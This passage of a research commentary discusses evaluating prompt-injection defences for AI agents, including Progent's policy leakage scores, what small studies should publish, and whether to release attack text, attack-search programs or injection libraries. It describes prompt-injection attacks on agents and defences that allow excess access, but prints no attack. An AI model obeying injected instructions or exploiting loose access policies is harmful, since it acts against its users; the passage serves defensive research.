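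Attacks that stay within the policy remain the largest gap. *Ajar* (2026) measured how much unneeded access Progent's policies allow. Progent's leakage score, where lower is better, was 0.10 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.13 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Freezing the initial policy raised the Sonnet score to 0.16. The policies are therefore looser than necessary, but these scores don't measure how often an attacker could exploit the excess access.

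### What a small study should publish

Narisetty and colleagues name the scripts that run their study and say that they have kept the raw logs, but the paper links to neither. The most useful addition would be a table with one row for each case, condition and run. It would have only 1,440 rows, each giving the user task, the attacker's goal, whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task. Readers could then calculate the prevention rate, estimate the correlation between related cases and check whether a single Slack goal produced most of the successes. They could also run a sign test that treats each Slack task as one observation, which would give a p-value of 0.008 if attack success fell on all eight tasks.

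Others also need:

- the exact versions of the model, benchmark and defence, with all settings
- the full logs, including the policies and the calls that Progent blocked
- the scoring code and any corrections made by hand
- the cases left out, with the reasons
- the attack text, and how many versions the team tried before choosing it

The hardest decision is whether to publish the attack text. Others need it to judge how strong the attack was, but somebody might use it on a real product. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that outsiders can rerun almost none of the adaptive attackers on new models, because most research teams withhold the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse. The one open attacker it identifies had very little success even against an earlier generation of models. *AutoDojo*, by contrast, released both its search program and a library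 of finished injections.

Releasing a library of attacks lets others check the published figures, but the library becomes a static attack set as soon as developers can train against it. A search program can produce new attacks on new defences, so releasing one is more useful to testers but also more dangerous if misused.

There is a strong case for publishing the template in this study, because it did no better overall than an already public attack and it targets a defence whose code anyone can download. A team whose attack works on a widely used product has more reason to warn the company first and give the text only to researchers it trusts. The team can still publish the outcome of every case, a general description of the attack and its success rate on the undefended model. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the withheld text, so that anyone who later receives the attack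 can confirm it is the one the team tested.
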